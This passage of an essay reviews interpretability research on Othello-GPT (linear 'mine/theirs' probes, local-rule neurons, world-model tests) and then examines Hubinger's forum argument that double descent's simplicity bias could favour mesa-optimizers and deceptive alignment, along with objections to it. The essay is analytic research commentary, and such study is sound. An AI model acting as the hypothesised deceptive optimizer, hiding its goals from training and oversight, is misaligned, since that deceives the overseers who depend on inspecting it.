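A toy example shows what had gone wrong. Suppose a network stores two numbers. The first, *m*, is +1 if the disc on a certain square belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The second, *t*, is +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour is then *c* = *m* × *t*, where +1 means black and −1 means white.

| To move | *t* | Owner of the disc | *m* | Colour *c* |
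|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +1 | player to move | +1 | +1 (black) |
| Black | +1 | opponent | −1 | −1 (white) |
| White | −1 | player to move | +1 | −1 (white) |
| White | −1 | opponent | −1 | +1 (black) |

A linear probe calculates *am* + *bt* + *d*, with *a*, *b* and *d* fixed in advance, and answers "black" if the result is above zero. To get the two black discs right, it needs

*a* + *b* + *d* > 0 and −*a* − *b* + *d* > 0

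Adding these together gives *d* > 0. To get the two white discs right, it needs

−*a* + *b* + *d* < 0 and *a* − *b* + *d* < 0

which add up to *d* < 0. No values of *a*, *b* and *d* meet all four conditions, so every linear probe gets at least one row wrong, although the network stores both numbers in the simplest possible way.

If a probe is trained only on positions with black to move, *t* is always +1 and *c* equals *m*. With white to move, *c* equals −*m*, which is why Nanda's two probes pointed in opposite directions. Training a probe to predict *m* doesn't require separating the positions by whose turn it is.

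A non-linear probe can calculate the colour from both numbers as

*c* = |*m* + *t*| − 1

and two neurons are enough to produce the absolute value. Nanda guessed that the probe in the original paper had learned something similar. This would also explain why the original edits worked. One way to make such a probe change its answer from black to white is to lower *m*, the number that the rest of the network relies on. The edits were therefore good evidence that the network used the board, but they couldn't show in what form it stored the colours.

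### Changing one number

Nanda then tried a much simpler edit. He took the network's activations after layer 4 and reversed the sign of their component along the mine/theirs direction for one square. On his first attempt, the network's predictions changed to fit a board with that square's piece flipped.

He called these edits the weakest part of the work. He had a handful of case studies, which he hadn't picked for their success, but no systematic test. Some edits worked only after he adjusted the size of the change or moved it to layer 3, and editing two squares at once had a weaker effect. Moves that an edit made legal were usually less probable than moves that had been legal all along. In these positions the network gave a legal move a probability of about 1 in 7 and an illegal one about 1 in 60,000, so even a rise to 1 in 55 would be a large effect.

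Nanda did the investigation in about 20 hours over two and a half days, as an experiment in doing research fast, and warned that some details were probably wrong. The task was also easier for his probes than for the original ones because he left out the first and last five moves of each game.

### The recorded prediction

After finishing the work, Nanda heard that two people had already disagreed about what the result would be. Olah had recorded a prediction that the non-linear probe was computing on top of a linear representation. Martin Wattenberg of Harvard, a co-author of the original paper, thought the representation was truly non-linear. Nanda reports this second-hand and gives no probabilities, so the scoring rule for forecasts can't be applied.

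Olah and Wattenberg both co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, so neither was new to the hypothesis. Their disagreement is therefore better evidence that the result was in doubt than Nanda's memory of having been unsure. Olah's prediction could easily have failed, but it was fairly unspecific, since the linear hypothesis implies that directions exist but not what they represent. As far as Nanda's account shows, nobody predicted "mine" and "theirs" before he looked at the neuron.

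### What the follow-up papers added

Wattenberg then wrote up the result for an academic workshop with Nanda and Andrew Lee of the University of Michigan, as *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023). Lee ran all the experiments, which used the original network and compared probes on 1,000 games excluded from the probes' training data.

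| What the probe reads | Kind of probe | Accuracy in the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | linear | 75.0% |
| Black, white or empty | non-linear | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours or empty | linear | 99.6% |

With the new labels, the simpler probe was slightly better than the complicated one.

The paper also supplied the systematic test of edits that the post had lacked. To change the owner of a disc, Lee added a fixed vector to the residual stream in each layer:

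*x*′ = *x* + *αv*

Here *x* is the residual stream, *v* is the direction for "mine" or "yours" on that square, and *α* sets the size of the change. On a benchmark of 1,000 cases set up like the original one, this edit left an average of 0.10 errors per case, compared with 0.12 for the original method, which used repeated gradient descent, and 2.72 with no edit. This is stronger evidence than the case studies, although both methods were so accurate that the difference between them hardly matters. The new edit gets the same effect with less work from the researcher.

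Lee also found a direction for whether the latest move had captured a given disc, which nobody had been looking for. Subtracting it cut the average number of errors from 1.69 to 0.49. The effect is weaker than that of changing the disc's owner directly, but it shows that the linear approach could lead to new findings about the network as well as a simpler description of a known one.

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), a group at Harvard, repeated the main result on networks they had trained themselves. They got at most 75.8% accuracy with the colour labels and 99.5% with mine and yours. They wrote that Nanda's post had pointed to a linear encoding "albeit without an interpretable representation", which is odd, because the mine/theirs reading is the post's main point.

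Their most useful experiments were on smaller networks. A network with a single layer and a single attention head predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes recovered the board from one-layer networks about as accurately as from the first layer of the eight-layer network, where accuracy was 90.8%. But when the group edited a one-layer network's representation of the board, its predictions did not change to match. A four-layer network responded to edits much as the eight-layer one did.

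In the eight-layer network, the edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. In the last two layers they had no apparent effect on the next move, even though the probes there were close to their most accurate, so probe accuracy alone would have been a poor guide to where to edit. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the network has finished using its representation of the board by those layers.

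### Linear in whose terms?

Othello-GPT represents pieces linearly as "mine" and "yours" but non-linearly as black and white, so the measurements by Li's group were correct. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg say that their results do not contradict the earlier paper.

One difficulty for the hypothesis is that whether a representation counts as linear can depend on which feature someone is looking for. The paper includes an example from Wattenberg of a network that calculates gravity, in which one neuron holds the square of the distance between two objects. Someone looking for distance would call this a non-linear representation, but someone looking for squared distance, which Newton's law uses, would call it linear. The paper acknowledges that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder".

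If a linear probe fails, a supporter of the hypothesis can always say that the researcher chose the wrong feature. William Prout's supporters could have said something similar about chlorine, and they would have been right, since the gas is a mixture of isotopes. Colour in Othello-GPT also combines two things, whose turn it is and whether the disc belongs to that player. But a supporter could defend a false hypothesis in the same way. If Nanda's probes had failed too, he could have kept trying other labels.

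The defence is more convincing here because the evidence for the new labels goes beyond how well a probe fits them. Nanda got the labels from a neuron inside the network, and they follow from the symmetry of the rules. The directions that the probes learned also worked for changing the network's predictions. An arbitrary relabelling of the board would be unlikely to have all of these properties.

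Lee, Canby and colleagues separate a strong form of the hypothesis, that networks represent all features as directions, from a weak form, that they represent some features this way. The strong form has counterexamples, such as language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, as modular addition networks do with numbers. The weak form is very hard to refute, because no single failure counts against it. The survey argues that a testable claim must specify the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data. The claim about Othello-GPT specifies all four, so the result is evidence about only one network playing random games.

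### Which idea deserves the credit?

The reanalysis does better on the five tests than most forum work. Olah recorded his prediction before the result, and Nanda wrote down a more specific guess before he trained his first probe. People could use the directions he found to change the network's output as they expected. The results also count against one rival account, in which the later layers can use the board only by decoding a non-linear representation. They don't settle whether the network has one coherent model of the board, which several groups have since studied. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), for example, repeats the search for a board in a range of other language models.

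Most of the credit for the reanalysis belongs to two ideas, the linear hypothesis and activation patching. The hypothesis gave Nanda a reason to doubt a published result when he had no specific objection to it. It also served as what Lakatos called a positive heuristic, a guide to where to look. Activation patching then led him to the neuron, which provided the labels that the hypothesis could not. The hypothesis grew out of research on word vectors, and both ideas concern how networks work rather than what goals they have.

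There is little alignment vocabulary for the deletion test to remove. Nanda writes that playing legal moves is the only thing Othello-GPT "cares about" when he discusses why the network spends so much capacity on the board. His argument stays the same if this is replaced with "training rewarded only legal moves". His three-part write-up mentions alignment directly only once, in a long list of ideas for further work. Some researchers hope to make a model safe by listing all its features and checking for dangerous ones, and Nanda suggests that Othello-GPT might be a decent place to test whether such a list is possible.

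Concern about alignment influenced which questions people asked and helped fund the research. Nanda says his real goal is to reverse-engineer large language models, and a non-linear board representation would have been a setback for that. Even the original academic paper had some support of this kind, through co-author David Bau, who had funding from Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund, both of which gave money to AI safety research.

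Other people drew larger conclusions from the original experiment. A LessWrong post explaining it is titled *Large language models learn to represent the world*, although the network was small and trained only on Othello moves. Nanda was more careful, and headed one section of his write-up "This is not about world models". He thought Li's group had already shown that a network trained on prediction can form a world model, and that his own results slightly strengthened the evidence for this.

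Nanda argued that whether large language models do the same was a separate question, and that the details of Othello-GPT would not help much to answer it. He estimated that the board takes up 128 of the 512 dimensions in Othello-GPT's residual stream, two for each square. The network has room for this because it has no other task. A language model has many other uses for the space, and Nanda thought it might produce legal chess moves with methods that need less of it, such as looking up where a piece last moved.

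## Does Othello-GPT have a model of the board or a collection of local rules?

Nanda's reanalysis showed in what form Othello-GPT stores the board, but not how the network works out the board from a list of moves or the legal moves from the board. In summer 2024, four researchers in a training programme that Nanda ran studied both questions. They concluded in an interim report, posted on the forums, that the network probably does both with a "bag of heuristics", many separate rules that each cover a small part of the board. They could not rule out that it also contains a single short algorithm.

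### From moves to a board

The most fully described rule concerns four squares in a line: A4, on the edge of the board, B4, C4 and D4. Neuron 421 in layer 1 activates when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 toward "theirs".

This is a reasonable guess about a capture. Whoever played on A4 must have trapped at least one disc, and D4 is one of the four central squares, which have discs on them from the start. If that player trapped the discs on B4 and C4 against their own disc on D4, all three squares now belong to the opponent of the player about to move. But the guess can be wrong if the move on A4 captured discs in another direction instead. When the group looked at such cases, they found that the network took longer to settle on the right owners, with later layers making the correction.

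The group also traced how the neuron gets its information about B4. A neuron in layer 0 inhibits it, but three attention heads switch off the inhibiting neuron if they detect an earlier move on B4. The rule applies only to this line of squares, not to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board.

Probes on every layer gave similar evidence. The network's representation of a square often swung back and forth through the early layers before settling at around layer 5, as expected if the network were adding up many rules that are usually right.

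### From the board to legal moves

The evidence for the second job is more systematic. There are 1,036 lines of discs, or patterns, that can make a move legal, between 15 and 18 for each playable square. The group checked which neurons are active exactly when one of a set of patterns is present, using a standard score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of boards activating the neuron that contain one of its patterns. Recall is the share of boards with such a pattern that activate the neuron. An F1 above 0.99 requires both to be above 0.98.

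Across 60,000 boards, 610 neurons reached that level. Those in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of the 1,036 patterns, or 90.6% when the threshold was lowered to 0.9.

A neuron can respond to a pattern without affecting the output, so the group also switched the neurons off. In layers 3 to 6, this lowered the probability of the relevant move by an average of only 1.5%, while other squares changed by 0.03%. In the last layer, switching off a pattern neuron raised the move's probability by 15% on average. The group suggests that these neurons lower the probability of moves that earlier layers have made too probable, because every legal move is equally likely in random games.

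So the effect in the middle layers is specific to the right square, but very small. Several neurons may detect each pattern, so that the others make up for the loss of one. Nanda had noted that the network's makers trained it with dropout, which encourages this kind of backup. Alternatively, the network may rely mostly on something other than single neurons. Switching neurons off one at a time can't distinguish these explanations.

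### Why a transformer might need local rules

A commenter on the post gave a reason to expect something like this from any transformer. A person following a game of Othello keeps a board in mind and updates it after each move. Othello-GPT can't do this because each layer can read only what earlier layers have produced at previous positions in the move list. Suppose the network finishes its board for move 20 in layer 5. Later positions can read that board only from layer 6 onward, but the board for move 21 has to be ready by layer 5, so the network can't compute it by updating the finished board for move 20.

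The network can therefore build on past boards only while they are still incomplete, for example when rules of thumb have produced a board that is probably right. The commenter had tried to imagine hand-coding a more systematic method into the weights and had not come up with much. Another participant pointed out that the obvious method can take up to 60 sequential steps, but the network has eight layers.

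Unlike the phrase "bag of heuristics", this argument identifies a cause that someone could change. A network should have less need for local rules if it carries its state forward from move to move or sees the board directly. One participant guessed that a network that sees the board directly would learn an exact method.

### An automated search for rules

In November 2025, two of the four researchers and three new colleagues published *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025). To find the rules automatically, they fitted a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicts how active its neuron will be from a sequence of at most four yes-or-no questions, such as whether D1 is "theirs" and whether E2 is "mine". In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

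The team then replaced those neurons with the trees' predictions, a whole layer or several layers at a time, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed the neurons instead, its accuracy dropped sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6. This is better evidence than the small effects from 2024 because the rules were accurate enough to replace the neurons.

They also tested whether the rules are as specific as they look. For each playable square, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one on a diagonal and one on a row or column. They switched off every neuron whose tree matched one of these patterns, then compared boards that had only that pattern with boards that had only the other. Outside the central 16 squares, the move's probability fell to less than 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases with the matching pattern and 0.76% of cases with the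 other.

That tenfold difference is evidence for the rules, but the first figure also means that the move kept at least some of its probability more than nine times out of ten. Singh and colleagues infer that the network has other ways of predicting legal moves. They also cite a 2025 forum post in which Jim Maar identified circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next. These circuits do not consist of local rules, so they are mild evidence against the idea that single neurons do all the computation behind the predictions. They are compatible with the comment about past boards, which allows the network to reuse partly processed information.

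### How much of the board can a probe get without captures?

All of this assumes that the probes find a board the network has computed. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, October 2026) questions how much a probe's accuracy shows. Anyone with the list of moves knows which squares are empty and who placed each disc. A disc that has never been flipped still belongs to the player who placed it, so a probe could get many squares right even if the network never computed any captures.

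Garg measured this by training classifiers on who played each square and when, without the results of any captures. Their accuracy is the floor. The ceiling is 100%, because the moves fully determine the board. A probe's normalized score is the share of the gap that it closes:

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

| Labels | Floor | Linear probe | Share of gap | Non-linear probe | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
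| Black, white or empty | 80% | 74% | −30% | 89% | 45% |
| Mine, theirs or empty | 81% | 99% | 92% | 98% | 92% |

The linear probe for black and white did worse than classifiers that ignored captures. A linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" recovered nearly all of the accuracy lost by ignoring captures, so the re-test strongly supports Nanda's relabelling. The 45% figure for the non-linear colour probe is probably too low, because Garg trained it on fewer positions than Li and colleagues used. Their probe was wrong on only 1.7% of squares, which would close about 90% of the gap if classifiers that ignore captures were equally accurate on their games.

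The re-test shows that the network computes captures, but it doesn't show how. As Garg points out, the baseline would be higher if it included rough rules for captures. The rule about A4 is one such rule, and nobody has measured how well a few thousand of them would do without the network.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether the network keeps a second copy of the board, which the probes leave open. At the end of layer 5, a linear probe was right 99.4% of the time. After they removed the directions it had used, a newly trained probe was right only 33% of the time, no better than guessing among three answers. That layer therefore seems to have only one linear representation of the board.

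### Reaching the same board by different routes

Researchers can also test for a world model without looking inside the network, usually by checking whether the network's next move is legal. This check can be misleading. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

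"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proposes two stricter tests. In the compression test, two different openings lead to the same board, and the network should accept the same continuations after both. The network accepts a continuation if it gives every move in the sequence a probability above 1%. In the distinction test, the openings lead to different boards, and the continuations the network accepts should differ where the legal ones do. Precision is the share of the differences in the network's predictions that are real, and recall is the share of the real differences that the network reproduces.

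Vafa and colleagues ran these tests on the original Othello-GPT and on a second network that Li's group had trained on human tournament games. They also had each network play games in which they replaced some of its moves with other legal ones.

| Training games | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall | Fully legal games with 10% of moves replaced at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
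| Random legal moves | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% |
| Human tournaments | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 5% |

Whatever rules the random-play network uses, they almost always produce the same predictions for the same board, even when the moves came in a different order. This is strong evidence for a world model in the ordinary sense, and it doesn't depend on choosing the right labels for a probe.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, a paper by two University of Copenhagen researchers, looked for a representation of the board in seven other language models trained on Othello games. When trained on all the random games, every model predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time, but the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% when the models had to produce two moves in a row. The researchers then searched for a linear map to align one model's activations with another's. For models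 trained on random games, the activations were 74% to 93% similar after this mapping.

"Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis" presents the similarity between different models' activations as considerably stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. That seems doubtful, because the models were trained on only 20,000 games each and still made illegal moves 27–38% of the time. Models that make so many mistakes can have similar activations without representing the board correctly, for example because they all track which squares are occupied.

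### Using the board for something new

A year after the compression test, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reported a much less favourable result from giving trained networks new tasks. The main example was a transformer that predicted planetary orbits almost perfectly. After a little extra training on the forces between planets and their suns, its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which was different for each sample of solar systems.

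For Othello, they randomly labelled each board 0 or 1, trained the network briefly on 100 labelled move sequences, and looked at the labels it gave to other sequences. If the network generalized by board, sequences that reached the same board would get the same label, and those that reached different boards would often get different ones. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels and scored both properties, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

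A transformer trained to predict legal Othello moves scored 0.70 for giving the same board the same label and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer that had never seen Othello before the labelling task scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict legal moves had apparently not made the network more likely to generalize by board. It was more likely to give two different boards the same label if they had the same legal moves. When networks retrained to output the whole board got it wrong, the incorrect board often had the same legal moves as the true one.

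Vafa and colleagues cite the 2024 forum post as evidence of heuristics instead of a coherent world model. But their results don't show that their network lacked a model of the board. They used a larger transformer than Othello-GPT and only 210 ten-move openings, all containing the same moves in different orders. The network may also stop using the board before its last layers, as Hazineh and colleagues suggested for theirs. The legal moves might then be easier to use than the board for a new task that builds on those layers. Attaching the new task to layer 5 instead could test this.

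The 2025 paper also provides a weak test of the comment about past boards, because it includes recurrent networks, which do carry their state forward from move to move. At the simpler task of tracking a position on a short line, the transformer did worse than every recurrent network. In Othello, the results were mixed. The simplest recurrent network did best on the paper's combined measure, and the LSTM, a more elaborate one, did worst. Nobody looked inside these networks for local rules, which the comment was about.

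### Are the two descriptions rivals?

The answer depends on what "world model" means. If it means an internal representation of the board that the network uses to make predictions, Othello-GPT has one. The bag of heuristics then describes how the network builds and uses that representation, so the two accounts are compatible. The second half of the heuristics account depends on the board, because the pattern neurons respond to combinations of "mine", "theirs" and "empty", and the decision trees take the state of the squares as input. The trees worked about as well when Singh and colleagues gave them the board as read from the network's activations.

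Some people mean more than this by "world model". In the comments under his post, Nanda described a world model as "an actual algorithm, with causal links and moving parts", in contrast to a mass of surface statistics. If that means one general procedure for captures that applies anywhere on the board, the rule about A4 is evidence against it. The model's representation of the board also keeps changing in the early layers, as if later rules were correcting earlier ones, which a general procedure gives no reason to expect.

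Another comment on the 2024 post makes even this contrast less sharp. When a computer runs an ordinary program for checking Othello moves, it carries out a long series of local checks. If it did them all at once, an observer might see only a heap of unrelated rules, even though the program is a few lines long. On this view, the important question is whether a short description would generate all the rules. The rules of Othello generate the 1,036 patterns, but nobody knows whether a short description would also generate the network's rules for working out captures.

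Probes and edits of the board can't distinguish a general procedure from local rules, since both would produce the same board. A better experiment would be to train a new network only on games in which nobody captures discs along the line from A4 to D4, then test it on games where somebody does. A network with a general procedure should handle the missing line, while one that learned separate rules should fail there and do well elsewhere. Li and colleagues ran a similar-looking experiment in which they left out all games that began on C5. But the remaining games still included captures along every line, so a network with only local rules would have passed.

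By the five tests, "bag of heuristics" is more than a label. It led people to neurons that they could replace with simple rules, and it includes a falsifiable claim, that the rules are independent of one another. That claim is its least secure part. More than half of the neurons in layer 5 don't fit a simple tree, and Maar's circuits work differently.

### Does a network that is trained to win lose its world model?

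Commenters on Nanda's post had already argued about the tournament network's poor results in 2023. One noticed that the network trained on good play seemed to have a much worse world model, and suggested training on legal moves first and freezing that part. Another expected this to fail if training went on long enough, arguing that a system trained by reward will eventually ignore or drop any knowledge that doesn't help it get the reward. The commenter imagined a version of Othello with a button that wins the game on the first turn, where the perfect player would press the button and never learn anything else about Othello.

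This is an alignment reading because the commenter drew a conclusion about safety from it. Some researchers hope to check a system by examining its model of the world, or to add safety rules that refer to that model. If reward training removes whatever the system doesn't need, it may remove the parts these researchers are looking for.

A third participant asked for evidence that realistic training ever gets that far, and pointed out that two networks can play identically even if one uses a world model and the other uses heuristics. The commenter agreed that most systems would keep traces of a world model except on simple problems, but thought Othello was simple enough for those traces to have disappeared already.

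The Othello evidence doesn't support that last step. Li's group trained the tournament network to predict human moves, just as they trained the other one to predict random moves. They never rewarded the tournament network for winning, and it started from random weights, so it had no world model to lose.

The random-play network also trained on 180 times as many games as the tournament network (about 23.8 million versus 132,588). In the Copenhagen experiments, models trained on 200,000 random games still made illegal moves 14–21% of the time, which suggests that the random-play network might also have done poorly with so few games.

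The amount of data is probably not the whole explanation, though. In their 2024 paper, Vafa and colleagues also trained transformers on routes through Manhattan. A network trained on 2.9 million shortest routes scored 0.10 on compression, and one trained on 31 million nearly shortest routes scored 0.05, so ten times more data of much the same kind didn't help. A network trained on 91 million random walks scored 0.50. This suggests the milder conclusion that networks learn little about situations their training data rarely contain. Sensible drivers and good Othello players avoid many situations, so the training data for a network that imitates them won't contain those situations, with or without a reward.

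AlphaZero provides some evidence against the stronger claim, since it learned chess by playing against itself to win and still picked up many human chess concepts. The commenter could reply that its training stopped too early, but the same reply could be made about any world model found in a system trained by reward. The claim about unlimited training therefore rules out almost nothing that anyone could observe.

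A version of the commenter's claim that applied to real training runs would be easy enough to test. Researchers could continue training the random-play network with a reward for winning, and measure its probe accuracy and compression score as its play improved. They would also train a second copy for just as long on the games the first one played, but only to predict the moves. If the board representation weakened in both copies, the likely cause would be the narrower range of positions in those games. If it weakened only in the copy that received the reward, that would support the commenter's claim.

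## Do double descent and lottery tickets say anything about deceptive models?

The claim that reward training removes a network's world model went well beyond the Othello experiments behind it. Between 2019 and 2021, some forum writers had drawn even bolder conclusions from two other findings, double descent and the lottery ticket hypothesis. Both concern which network training produces when many would fit the data, which is also the central question about deceptive alignment. These writers argued that training may favour hidden optimizers, or even that a large network contains deceptive parts before training begins.

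### Test error that falls twice

Modern neural networks often do well on new data even though they have enough parameters (adjustable numbers, such as weights) to memorize random labels. Statistics textbooks used to warn against having too many parameters, because a model with too few misses the pattern in the data and one with too many also fits the random noise. By this reasoning, a model's error on new examples should fall and then rise as the model grows.

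Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, showed both observations on one curve. They trained a simple model on 10,000 images of handwritten digits and varied the number of features it could use. As they added features, test error fell, then rose to a peak at 10,000 features, where the model had just enough features to fit every training image but could not classify new digits at all. With more features, the error fell again, to below its earlier minimum. They called this pattern double descent, and the point where a model first fits all its training data the interpolation threshold.

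In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found the pattern in modern image classifiers and translation transformers. They defined the effective complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it gets close to zero training error. Test error peaks where this number roughly equals the number of training examples. Longer training raises the effective complexity, so a single large network can pass through the peak as it trains. More data can also raise test error by moving the peak toward larger networks. For some transformers, training on 4.5 times as many examples made translation worse.

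### The peak in a two-point regression

An example that can be worked by hand shows the mechanism. Suppose the right answer is always 1, and a model predicts it with a weighted sum of up to three features. The first feature is always 1. The other two are irrelevant, and on new examples each is randomly +1 or −1. The model is trained on two examples whose labels contain measurement errors.

| Training example | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Label |
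|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| B | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |

Gradient descent that starts with all weights at zero finds the weights with the lowest squared training error. If several sets of weights are tied, it finds the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, called the minimum-norm solution.

| Features used | Weights | Training error | Error on new examples | Sum of squared weights |
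|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.9, 2.0 | 0 | 4.01 | 4.81 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.9, 0.02, 0.20 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

With two features, only one pair of weights fits both labels. The second feature differs by 0.1 between the examples, so it needs a weight of 2 to account for the 0.2 difference in the labels, which is entirely noise. On new examples this model predicts 2.9 or −1.1. The third feature lets the model fit the same noise with a weight of about 0.2, which does little harm to its predictions.

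In *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, Nakkiran (2019) derived the effect for random data. With *n* examples and a larger number *d* of parameters, the expected error, not counting the noise in the new labels themselves, is about

(1 − *n*/*d*) *B* + *σ*² *n*/(*d* − *n*)

where *B* is the sum of the squared true weights and *σ*² is the variance of the noise. The first term shrinks as more data reveals more of the true rule. The second comes from fitting noise, and it grows without limit as *n* approaches *d*. Past that point the error is about *σ*²*d*/(*n* − *d*), which falls again.

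With *d* = 1,000, *B* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, the error falls from 0.51 with 500 examples to 0.19 with 900, rises to about 10 with 999, and falls to 0.10 with 1,100. A model that always predicted zero would have an error of 1.

### Hubinger's argument

Evan Hubinger, the lead author of "Risks from Learned Optimization", wrote two forum posts about double descent in December 2019. The first explained the new results, and the second, *Inductive biases stick around* (2019), explained why he thought they mattered for safety. Together they make roughly this argument:

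1. Past the peak, larger networks do better on new data than smaller ones, although all of them fit the training data. The improvement must come from the inductive bias of training.
2. That bias is approximately a preference for simple solutions.
3. Past the peak, larger networks are therefore simpler than smaller ones.
4. Optimizers are simple, compressed policies.
5. The preference for simplicity will therefore continue to favour mesa-optimizers as networks grow.
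6. It could also favour deceptive alignment.

Hubinger was more tentative about the last point, which he took from theoretical work on simple programs and circuits. Only the first premise describes an experimental result.

Some people expected inductive bias to stop mattering as machine learning scaled up. In Bayesian statistics, a prior (the probabilities assigned before seeing the data) has less influence as data accumulates. Hubinger replied that past the peak, all further gains come from the prior implicit in the training method. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, commented that more data reduces the influence of inductive bias if the model stays the same size, whereas a larger model increases it if the data stays the same.

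### Is there a second descent in practice?

Shah thought it very implausible that larger models are simpler, and he took this as a reason to doubt double descent. He accepted that the effect occurs in some situations, but not that it occurs in most realistic ones.

He had noticed that Belkin's group often changed the learning method at the threshold in their experiments. Below it, for example, they started each neural network from the weights of the previous, smaller one. When they trained every network from scratch, accuracy at the threshold was about 85% instead of 80%, and the peak was much less clear. Another commenter found a similar problem with the decision trees. The group had made a single tree larger up to the threshold and then averaged more and more trees, and averaging was already known to help.

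Experiments by Nakkiran's group convinced Shah that the effect was real, but most of them used training data in which 10–20% of the labels were random, and the peak was small or absent without this noise. A commenter called samsamoa said that the effect appears only if training goes on far longer than necessary. If engineers stop training when performance on held-out data stops improving, larger models are simply better. Hubinger agreed that early stopping would remove the peak, but still thought that larger models had a better inductive bias.

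OpenAI, where some of the work took place, also said that double descent occurs when models are trained without early stopping or other regularization. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests this may be why double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size.

Premise 3 also applies only to networks that fit their training data perfectly. Shah expected powerful AI systems to have far too much data to fit perfectly, as GPT-2 already did. Belkin and colleagues had made a similar point about ImageNet, a collection of about a million images in a thousand categories, which might take a billion weights to fit exactly. Shah didn't think this weakened the general case for mesa-optimizers, because he counted humans as mesa-optimizers produced by evolution, and they haven't memorized all their experience either.

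The two also disagreed about how to explain the curve in Bayesian terms. Hubinger imagined a learner that always picks the most probable hypothesis from a growing set. It would first find hypotheses that fit the data better and then, once the fit was perfect, ones with a higher prior probability. Shah objected that a Bayesian uses the prior from the start, and so might never choose a hypothesis that memorizes noise. Hubinger answered that real training may give the prior too little weight and use it mainly to break ties.

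The regression supports Hubinger here, at least for linear models. With two features, only one solution fits, so the preference for small weights makes no difference. Shah accepted this kind of explanation for changes in model size and data, but he didn't see how it could explain a second descent while a single network is being trained.

Another commenter asked whether the peak would still appear if one averaged the predictions of many plausible weight settings instead of choosing one. Work by Andrew Gordon Wilson's group at New York University soon suggested that averaging mostly removes it.

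### Two meanings of "simple"

The most damaging objection came from a commenter, John Maxwell, who wrote that people in machine learning use "simple" both for smooth functions, whose output changes gradually, and for functions with a short description. A random walk is smooth but takes a long description, while a tall square wave has a short description but isn't smooth.

Adding the third feature to the regression reduces the sum of squared weights from 4.81 to 0.85. The larger model is simpler in that its weights are smaller, but writing it down takes three numbers instead of two. Belkin's group meant simplicity in the sense of smaller weights. When they fitted ten points, the size of the weights was about 695 on their scale with 40 random features, compared with 159 with 4,000. The curve with 4,000 features was smoother, but the measurement doesn't show that it had a shorter description.

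Even this kind of simplicity depends on how the model is set up. In a blog post, Nakkiran and colleagues illustrated double descent with a polynomial of degree 1,000 that passes through every noisy point and still follows the true curve closely. A reader rescaled the basis functions that add up to the polynomial, which seemed just as natural, and the high-degree fit overfitted badly.

Premise 4 depends on the other meaning, because it assumes that a search procedure can have a short description. The argument therefore switches from small weights to short descriptions between premises 3 and 4, and the double descent experiments do not support that switch.

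A footnote in Hubinger's post contains a possible way around the problem. He writes that if two hypotheses fit the data equally well and one generalizes better, then by Occam's razor it must be simpler. But if we judge simplicity by how well a hypothesis generalizes, premise 3 only repeats premise 1. Premise 4 would then have to mean that optimizers generalize better, which is a different claim and needs its own evidence.

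Later research does narrow the gap. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) measured effective dimensionality, roughly the number of directions in which changing the weights would noticeably raise the loss. As image networks were made wider, it rose and fell with the test loss. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) reports that when both are trained and compressed, larger networks can take up less memory than smaller ones. This is close to the sense of "simple" that Hubinger needed, and he had suspected something like this result. Researchers are still working on explanations based on compression, as in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026).

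A network can be compressible without being an optimizer. Maxwell said that concluding a network is likely to be an optimizer because it is compressible is like arguing that a cat is likely to be a dog because both are mammals. A later comment on *Inductive biases stick around* also questions whether optimizers are compressible. A search program is short because it repeats the same few lines. But a basic network uses each weight only once per input, so every repetition needs its own set of weights, and training has to find each set separately. Recurrent networks are an exception because they apply the same weights repeatedly.

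An experiment could test premise 5 directly. Researchers would train networks of increasing width on mazes that can be solved either by search or by combining memorized routes, and keep only the networks with zero training error. They would then intervene on the activations to find out which networks search. If a larger share of the wider networks searched, that would support Hubinger's argument. Better scores on new mazes would not be enough to show this, since wider networks might be better at combining routes.

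### An old and ordinary effect

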